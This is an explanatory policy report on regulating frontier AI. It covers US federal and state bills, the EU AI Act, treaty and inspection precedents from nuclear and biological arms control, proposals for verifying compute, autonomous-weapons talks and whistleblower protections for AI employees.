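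Other members of Congress would give the job to other departments. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate powerful models before release and impose steep daily fines on developers that refused, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes another bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The Department of Energy has experience with nuclear secrets and supercomputers, and Homeland Security has experience with emergencies, but the Department of Commerce already employs the government's AI testers.

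None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July version as pending in committee, and every unfinished bill lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but to enact a law they will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, by Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the threat of a veto favours light rules. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

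### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November Amodei published a plan that goes further than most of the bills by letting the government stop a company from training a model as well as releasing it. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, government agencies or testers they licensed would examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. A company could not proceed with a model that became too capable without matching safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Developers would also have to assess models used only by their own staff, and outside evaluators would work in their offices as bank examiners do. Amodei also wants a "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to develop the next. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait.

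Amodei previously considered capping the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers limits based on what a model can do, because a developer can then go faster by making its models safer. Anthropic's proposals in June included fines that would be tied to a company's global revenue and increase with repeated violations.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside the company. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, called it "regulatory capture", which means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. This can begin when leading companies help write rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 4 percent of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million and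 0.04 percent of the revenue of one that earned $50 billion.

The best evidence for Sacks's suspicion is a confidential bill that Anthropic had offered to legislators that autumn. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the leaked text. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results.

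The word "imminent" could make the power hard to use. If a model had a 1 percent chance of causing a million deaths over the next few years, that would mean 10,000 expected deaths, yet its developer could argue in court that nothing was about to happen. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now, when officials can improvise.

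The charge fits the November plan less well. That plan no longer requires an imminent risk, and it would let an agency halt Anthropic's own training runs, which are the basis of its business. It would burden the few companies that can afford to build frontier models. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller firms, and the FRONTIER Act spares them through its tiers. Anthropic might still gain if the rules slowed its rivals more than they slowed Anthropic. Legislators can deal with that by judging each clause by its effects, regardless of who suggested it.

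A few hours after Amodei published his plan, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own. It called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but gave no government a role in enforcing them. If Congress rejected every rule that a developer supported because it feared regulatory capture, the result might be closer to OpenAI's plan, and the companies would continue to supervise themselves.

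Capture can also happen after a law has passed. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and they did not make clear to the agency how much power a new flight-control program had over the aircraft. That program contributed to both crashes. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would at least be separate companies from the developers, but a verifier with only five possible clients has a reason to keep them happy. Drug companies also pay for the FDA's reviews, through fees of more than $4 million for a typical new drug, but the money goes to the agency and a company can't choose its reviewers. An AI regulator could collect fees from developers and assign the verifiers itself.

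### State and European laws

Several governments have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and its AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026.

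| Law | What the largest developers must do | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No |
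| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | Yes, within the EU |

The American laws make companies explain themselves, and they protect employees who report dangers. California's statute, as published at Counsel Stack, defines a catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage figures as the federal bills. But a Californian developer that concludes its model poses such a risk can publish the finding and still release the model if it has followed its own framework.

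Both California and New York considered going further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul had it removed from the final law. Illinois introduced audits, and an auditor can discover that a company has not followed its published promises.

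Europe's law is the only one of the four that lets regulators take a model off the market. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, but does not need permission to continue. The AI Office can demand documents and test the model itself. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can tell the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing. The FDA has similar powers over drugs already on sale, but it also has to approve drugs before they are sold, which Europe's law does not require for models.

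The fines also differ greatly. For one violation, a company with $5 billion in annual revenue would pay at most $1 million in California, or 0.02 percent of that revenue. New York has the same limit for a first offence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine could reach $30 million for a violation that lasted 30 days. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, which would be $150 million for this company. A company competing for billions of dollars might accept California's fine as a cost of doing business, but the publicity would be harder to ignore.

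The effect of these laws also depends on how officials apply them. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the first year of SB 53, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI policy across the country and abroad. If officials accept vague frameworks, for example, other states may copy a law that requires very little.

### Expertise and politics

A regulator needs staff who understand the models they judge, but AI companies pay far more than the government does. In its June proposals, Anthropic (2026) called the evaluation of frontier AI a young discipline and was more confident about some of its suggestions than others. If a regulator made today's tests permanent requirements, companies could have to spend money on measurements that soon meant nothing.

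But an AI regulator would have far fewer companies to oversee than the FDA, which oversees thousands. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five leading AI developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building up a private industry of assessors. Governments can also attract technical staff. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no power to order anything, has recruited more than 100 since 2023. In Congress, SAFE follows the government testing approach, and Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also wants a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

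Politicians could misuse a legal power to block models, just as they could misuse the improvised licensing of 2026. Amodei asks for a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, and the Senate negotiators would let companies challenge decisions in court.

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from politics by putting them under commissions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five members with staggered terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The new bills would leave decisions with the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. A commission offers less protection than it once did, because President Trump dismissed an NRC member in 2025. It would still make a partisan decision harder to hide. The bills would be stronger if they separated the people who test a model from the politician who can block it, and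 required the test results to be public.

### What would happen to state laws

The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still have regulated how people used AI.

Companies develop a model once and sell it everywhere, so the strictest state can in practice set the rules for the whole country. Fifty different reporting deadlines would also add more to paperwork than to safety. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) addressed the concern that federal enforcement would be weak by letting state attorneys general receive the companies' confidential reports and help enforce a single federal standard.

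Opponents replied that a single standard is only as good as Congress makes it. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from later going beyond their current rules. Some conservatives also objected, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter". The July revision narrowed the clause but did not remove it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objected again in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

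The opponents' argument is stronger when the federal law mainly requires disclosure, because states would lose the right to experiment and gain little protection in return. Anthropic took roughly this view in June, when it said state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous. Its October draft would still have overridden some state laws, but in November Amodei again asked for a federal minimum that most states could exceed.

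Congress seems to be moving the same way, since none of the three bills of December 2026 would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs described hers as "a floor – not a ceiling", according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The drawback is that developers could face several sets of rules at once, which would be a nuisance for companies with billions in revenue but a heavier burden for the smaller ones that states may choose to cover.

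### Delay and foreign rivals

A delay would help foreign rivals more the more often it recurs. If a company produced three much stronger models a year and had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each one in its research, the waits would total 180 to 270 days. The company would lose less time than that because it could keep working with its older models, but the loss would grow with every generation.

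Government evaluators already working inside a company could begin testing long before a model was finished, and an emergency power would cause no delay until officials used it. The approvals in MONITOR and the waiting period in Amodei's plan are the measures most likely to let a foreign rival catch up, but they are also the ones that would give people time to find a fault before a model spread.

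An American regulator could ban the sale of a dangerous foreign model in the United States, as the EU can in Europe, but it could not inspect a company's laboratory in Beijing or order the company to stop training such a model there.

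## International treaties and inspection

An engineered microbe can cross a border in a traveller's lungs, and anyone with an AI model's file can send it abroad in minutes. Supporters of an international supervisor argue that national rules cannot contain either, because the country with the weakest rules endangers all the others. Countries racing to develop these technologies also need a rule that binds all of them and a way to check that the others obey it. Joy looked for precedents in the treaties on weapons of mass destruction.

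### The atomic proposals of 1946

Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, helped write the Acheson-Lilienthal report for the US government in early 1946. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still do safer atomic work, such as medical research. Joy described the plan as a form of relinquishment, in which nations would hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency.

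Oppenheimer and his colleagues doubted that inspection alone would be enough. If any country could run uranium plants to generate power, an inspector would have to work out whether it secretly meant to build a bomb. If only an international authority could run them, any national plant would be a violation, so inspectors would still have to find the plant but would not have to judge its purpose.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto, so the plan failed. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought the sanctions had doomed the Baruch Plan but that Stalin would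 almost certainly have rejected it anyway. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Both sides had real reasons, besides bargaining, not to go first. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet proposal would have had the United States disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. A country that leads in AI would face a similar choice if it had to slow down before it could verify that its rivals had slowed down too.

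### A ban without inspectors

Joy's other model was the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. It forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, and it now has 189 members (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Joy called the earlier American decision to abandon these weapons a "shining example of relinquishment".

The Biological Weapons Convention is a much less encouraging example of verification, because it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, many of them working for an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted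 the truth only in 1992.

A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto to prevent this kind of deadlock.

Joy wanted a verification system for GNR similar to the one for biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale". When he wrote this in 2000, diplomats in Geneva were still trying to create the one for biological weapons.

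### Why GNR is hard to inspect

Joy observed that verification becomes harder as forbidden work comes to resemble legitimate work. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans having microbes or machines in types or quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify, rather than banning particular ones. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory may use the same tanks, so an inspector has to judge what their owner intends, which the Acheson-Lilienthal report had tried to avoid.

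Even a fairly accurate inspection would raise many false alarms if few laboratories were guilty. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 laboratories are secretly making weapons, and that an inspection flags 90 percent of the guilty ones and 5 percent of the innocent. It would flag nine guilty laboratories and about 500 innocent ones, so fewer than 2 percent of those flagged would be guilty. Follow-up visits could clear most of the innocent, but each visit would cost money and reduce goodwill.

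Biological facilities can also be small. In the late 1990s the Pentagon built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment, partly to see whether intelligence agencies would notice it. The plant made only harmless microbes. Uranium enrichment, by contrast, needs special equipment and leaves traces that inspectors can measure.

Trade secrets are the third problem. A drug company's microbes and production methods may be worth billions of dollars, and an inspector could reveal them to a competitor or a foreign government. In the 1990s, Russian officials visited Pfizer sites in the United States under an agreement that let each side inspect the other's facilities. The visits made American companies more wary of inspection, and the agreement soon collapsed.

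The new legal protection for intellectual property that Joy proposed could help a company sue a rival that used its secrets, but it would do little to help the company if a foreign government had them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which Joy also cited, shows that inspecting a commercial industry is possible. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, and by 2023 they had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles its members had declared. Chemical inspectors can work from lists of dangerous substances and the weight each plant produces, but this method is harder to apply to biology because a small sample of microbes can multiply into a large quantity after the inspector leaves. No country has ever used its right under the chemical treaty to demand a surprise inspection of a suspected violator.

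Inspecting every laboratory that makes nanoscale materials would be expensive and would not address Joy's fear of self-replicating nanomachines, which nobody has yet built.

### The failed protocol and the talks in 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995. By early 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant sites, such as biodefence laboratories and certain vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites at random and could have investigated a suspicious site or outbreak if a member asked.

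The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator said the protocol would not catch cheats but would put national security and companies' secrets at risk. American drug companies had opposed random visits. That December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. When it resumed, members agreed only to hold annual meetings.

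The American objection had some force, because a government hiding a weapons laboratory would not declare it, and routine visits to declared sites would probably miss it. But the protocol could have been useful even if inspectors did not find every laboratory. Intelligence agencies could have compared declarations with their own information, and a government that cheated would have had to keep its work away from any site inspectors might visit. The Soviet programme would have been harder to run if foreigners could have asked to see Biopreparat's buildings.

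Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group must make recommendations in seven areas, including compliance and verification, to a review conference in 2027. The group had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session. Delegates had made progress on a body to review new science but still disagreed, as negotiators had in 2001, over transfers of biological materials and equipment. Some countries wanted easier access for peaceful uses, and others wanted to keep their right to refuse exports that might help someone make a weapon.

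The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in December that the Biological Weapons Convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The convention's permanent office has about four staff, while the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban has about 500. An agreement on scientific advice would help members keep up with AI tools for biology, but it would not provide for laboratory inspections.

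### The replies to relinquishment

Joy's critics thought relinquishment would fail even with better inspectors. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". His institute promoted using technology to overcome human limits. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised wealth, cures and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which were easier to detect.

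Dozens of countries could probably have built nuclear weapons, but only nine have them, so treaties and inspections seem to have slowed their spread. A nuclear treaty can do a lot of good even if a few countries break it. But if a single release of a self-replicating organism or machine could cause a global disaster, a treaty that stopped most developers would give much less protection.

Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real. But in *Promise + Peril* (2000), he argued that banning whole fields would drive them underground, where terrorists and other reckless people would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise". Like Kurzweil, More feared that partial relinquishment would disarm responsible people, so he wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster to defend themselves.

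Partial relinquishment can raise or lower the total risk, depending on how much danger the careful developers create themselves. Suppose careful developers have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and reckless ones a 3 percent chance. If the careful ones stop, the first risk disappears, but the world loses the defences they would have built. If this raises the reckless developers' risk to 6 percent, the total rises from about 5 percent to 6. If it raises their risk only to 4 percent, the total falls to 4. Max More and Ray Kurzweil assumed that losing the defences would matter more than removing the careful developers' risk, but neither tried to estimate the two effects.

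Kurzweil and More also objected that stopping genetic engineering would leave people to suffer and die. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because somebody might misuse the technology. More regarded ageing as a "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time, and thought survival alone was not a sufficient goal. These are strong arguments against stopping all genetic engineering, but they have little bearing on a ban on engineered plagues, because such plagues don't cure anyone.

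The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could choose what to ban. Foresight's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes his point that people still cannot say whether cars have been good for society on balance, so they can hardly judge inventions in advance. This objection is stronger against giving up a whole field than against banning one use of it. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, banned biological weapons without requiring its members to decide whether microbiology was good for the world.

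### Kurzweil's narrower version and Joy's answer

Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up particular designs while the rest of a field continued. One example was a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute against building machines that could replicate in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicators that carried their own instructions. Under nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", a machine would have to get the instructions for each copy from a secure central computer. If the machine escaped, its owners could stop sending the instructions.

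Kurzweil acknowledged that this would not work in ordinary biology, where every cell carries its own DNA. Scientists have since proposed a fine-grained limit for biology too, asking one another not to build mirror-image bacteria. Reckless developers would ignore even narrow limits, as More pointed out. Besides voluntary restraint, Kurzweil called for regulators, police surveillance and technical defences. He therefore disagreed with Joy mainly about how much to ban, and his own plan would still need a supervisor.

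The two men disagreed more sharply about defences. Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses, which also copy themselves. He estimated that the harm they did was less than 0.1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks, because antivirus software had developed in response. He expected society to respond much more strongly to a replicator that could kill.

Joy thought that GNR technologies were too powerful to shield against in time, and that developing shields would be at least as dangerous as the threats. He compared such shields to the American plan of the 1980s to shoot down Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had said that local defences might let through only a few percent of missiles, but that a shield for the whole country was nonsense.

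Self-replication makes leaks even more serious. If Drexler's imagined replicator doubled every thousand seconds, and a defence destroyed 99 percent of the machines once, the survivors would multiply back to the original number in under two hours. A continuous defence could still succeed by destroying the machines faster than they multiplied, as the immune system often does with germs. Kurzweil's example is also less reassuring because people can restore a computer from a backup but cannot restore a dead patient.

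Peterson's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk* quotes a later TED talk in which Joy said that more technology could not solve a problem of managing technology. "We can't fight at a million-to-one disadvantage," he said, calling for better policy, including the use of markets. By then he was relying less on treaties than he had in 2000.

### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

Leading AI companies have asked for an international supervisor. In a June 2026 memo by Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI called for an organisation that could coordinate action between countries, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Altman's November plan gave governments no part in enforcing limits, so it is unclear how much power OpenAI wants such a body to have.

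AI company employees made a more cautious request in their July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking only for help building the tools for a slowdown. The signatories wanted an international effort that covered both governance and technical tools (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Such tools would have to show that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026). Some experts compared this to nuclear arms control.

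The comparison with nuclear controls works better for frontier AI than for biology, because training a frontier model takes specialised chips that only a few factories can make. Inspectors could count these chips, much as the authority in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have kept track of uranium. A 90-day training run of 10^26 calculations would take roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the industry standard in 2023. The chips would use about 45 megawatts of electricity, enough to supply tens of thousands of homes, and that much power use would be difficult to hide.

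| What inspectors would check | How they could do it | How a cheat might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Track them from the factory and count them at their destination | Smuggle them, or make them in a secret factory |
| Data centres | Compare declared sites with power records and satellite pictures, then visit | Spread the work over many small sites |
| Training runs | Examine computing records and saved copies of partly trained models | Disguise training as ordinary use, or use undeclared chips |

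Inspectors could check a training run without watching all of it. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record the state of the model they were training. The developer would also keep a record of how it trained the model, and inspectors could repeat a small part of the training to see whether it produced the recorded result. Suppose a company secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run. If inspectors examined 300 chips at random and could recognise the forbidden work, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those 1,000. This method works only for chips that the inspectors know about.

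*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would go much further than the employees' letter. To prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10^24 calculations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in one place would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach the training limit.

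The draft avoids some of the difficulty of judging motives, because an undeclared cluster of chips would be a violation whatever its owner was doing with it. But a limit on computing weakens as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 calculations today would fit under the limit in a little over four years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the rules harder to verify. This is the relinquishment of knowledge that Joy proposed. Research is much harder to inspect than computing, because a researcher can have an important idea without using a large data centre.

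The proposal acknowledges that the world would lose some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and verification could leak sensitive information. The treaty could also make some kinds of authoritarian rule more likely, although the proposal rates this danger as smaller than under the present course. Leaks may be especially hard to prevent. Anthropic made METR redact most of its best evidence in case it helped competitors, and would presumably be even more reluctant to show it to an inspector from China.

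Support from American companies and their employees does not show that either the Chinese or the American government would accept inspectors. The employees' request to develop the tools first is still sensible, because neither government is likely to accept a limit it cannot check.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

For more than ten years, governments have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss autonomous weapons, which use AI to select and attack targets without a person's intervention. The talks concern armies more than companies, but they are a useful test of whether governments can agree to limit a technology they are racing to develop.

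Support for limits was broad before the convention's review conference in November 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years to produce a draft treaty. However, voting for a resolution commits a government to little. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* lists far fewer countries that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them.

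The support of 98 countries was not enough, because the convention decides by consensus and any of its 128 members can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered these weapons. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the members agreed instead that a group of experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide later whether the instrument should be binding.

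Negotiators told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that this was better than nothing. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026). The experts must now write a text, but the same countries can block it when it is finished.

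A binding treaty would also be hard to verify. A software update may be enough to remove the need for a person to approve each drone strike, and an inspector could not see the change from outside the drone. Armies would be as reluctant to show their targeting software to foreigners as drug companies were to show their production methods.

Countries that want binding rules could leave the convention's consensus system and write their own treaty, as they did for landmines in 1997. More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 five European neighbours of Russia gave notice that they were leaving it because they thought they might need landmines to defend themselves.

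## Protecting employees who report AI risks

An engineer who works on an AI model may know about a danger months before any inspector does, and can tell regulators where to look. Senator Chris Coons gave this reason for supporting a whistleblower law, citing concern about "how much more tech companies know" about the risks of their products than regulators, researchers and the public do (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

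A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to a superior, an authority or the public. Joy asked engineers to do this whatever the personal consequences, but those consequences keep many silent. An engineer who speaks up may lose her job and her shares, while almost all the benefit goes to strangers. Whistleblower laws try to reduce the risk by banning retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or other punishment for having reported. In the United States, most such laws covering private companies protect only people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers of frontier AI involve no illegal conduct.

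### What American law already protects

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Congress has protected one group of workers at a time. CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws protecting workers in nuclear energy in 1978, federal employees in 1989 and, later, airline workers. In finance, Congress acted only after disasters, passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the Enron fraud and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 crisis.

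California's law matters most for AI because several of the leading developers are based there. LawAI, a legal research group, considers the state's general whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for people at frontier AI companies. But that statute protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, and no American law forbids companies from training a model that might escape.

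The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud or breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An engineer could use it if she knew that her company had falsely told investors its testing was secure, but she would have to present the safety problem as a complaint about what the company told shareholders.

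New York's labour law is broader, because it also protects people in private companies who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal law uses the same standard for employees of federal contractors. This could already cover some AI engineers, since OpenAI and Google have both held Pentagon contracts. The text does not require the danger to be related to the contract, but a company could argue that Congress meant it to. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to widen the protection for defence contractors' staff, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). The House would also need to approve it.

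### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI, where he had worked on AI governance. His exit papers included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he refused to sign even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned).

A confidentiality agreement protects a company's secrets, but a non-disparagement agreement can forbid even criticism based entirely on public information. OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement also barred people from revealing that it existed, so the public could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no criticism or because they had agreed not to voice it.

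The news site Vox published the terms in May 2024. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in the documents. The company then released most former employees from the promise. The law offered Kokotajlo little protection, so his success depended on journalists.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

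- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- to let employees raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let the employee decide when the other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. But the letter asked for promises, which a company can withdraw, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause training.

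In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make these disclosures. Senator Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the agreements that year, according to the senator's office.

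OpenAI also disputes some former employees' accounts of why they lost their jobs. In April 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent its board a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He said OpenAI had told him the memo was part of the reason. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure and accused him of leaking information. Aschenbrenner answered that he had shared only a planning document, with the sensitive parts removed, to get comments from outside researchers.

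In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that her departure was unrelated to her concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove her dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders cannot rule it out either, because the public facts fit both accounts. A good whistleblower law would let an investigator or a court see the company's records and decide.

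### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats as co-sponsors. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. An "employer" can be almost any business that pays people for work, not just a frontier developer. For example, a nurse could use the bill to report a hospital's dangerous diagnostic software.

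The bill protects reports of any breach of federal law connected with AI and of security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. It also protects reports of a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

Congress already uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in the law for federal employees, so courts have experience with it. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that accidents had increased on a parkway that had too few officers on patrol, and her superiors later dismissed her. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In 2010 it ruled that her statement about the parkway qualified. A warning therefore doesn't have to concern a catastrophe. But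 the worst AI dangers, though extremely serious, may fit the test less easily than road accidents do, because they may be unlikely or years away.

An employee is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she reasonably believes she is reporting one of these problems. This generally means that she believes it and that a sensible person with her knowledge and training could believe it too. Without this rule, an engineer who warned of a disaster would be protected only if it happened.

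Under the bill, an employee may report to the attorney general, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she may report to a supervisor or to anyone she reasonably believes has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The bill also protects people who testify or assist in an official investigation. It does not protect disclosures to journalists, so it would not have covered Kokotajlo's public warnings.

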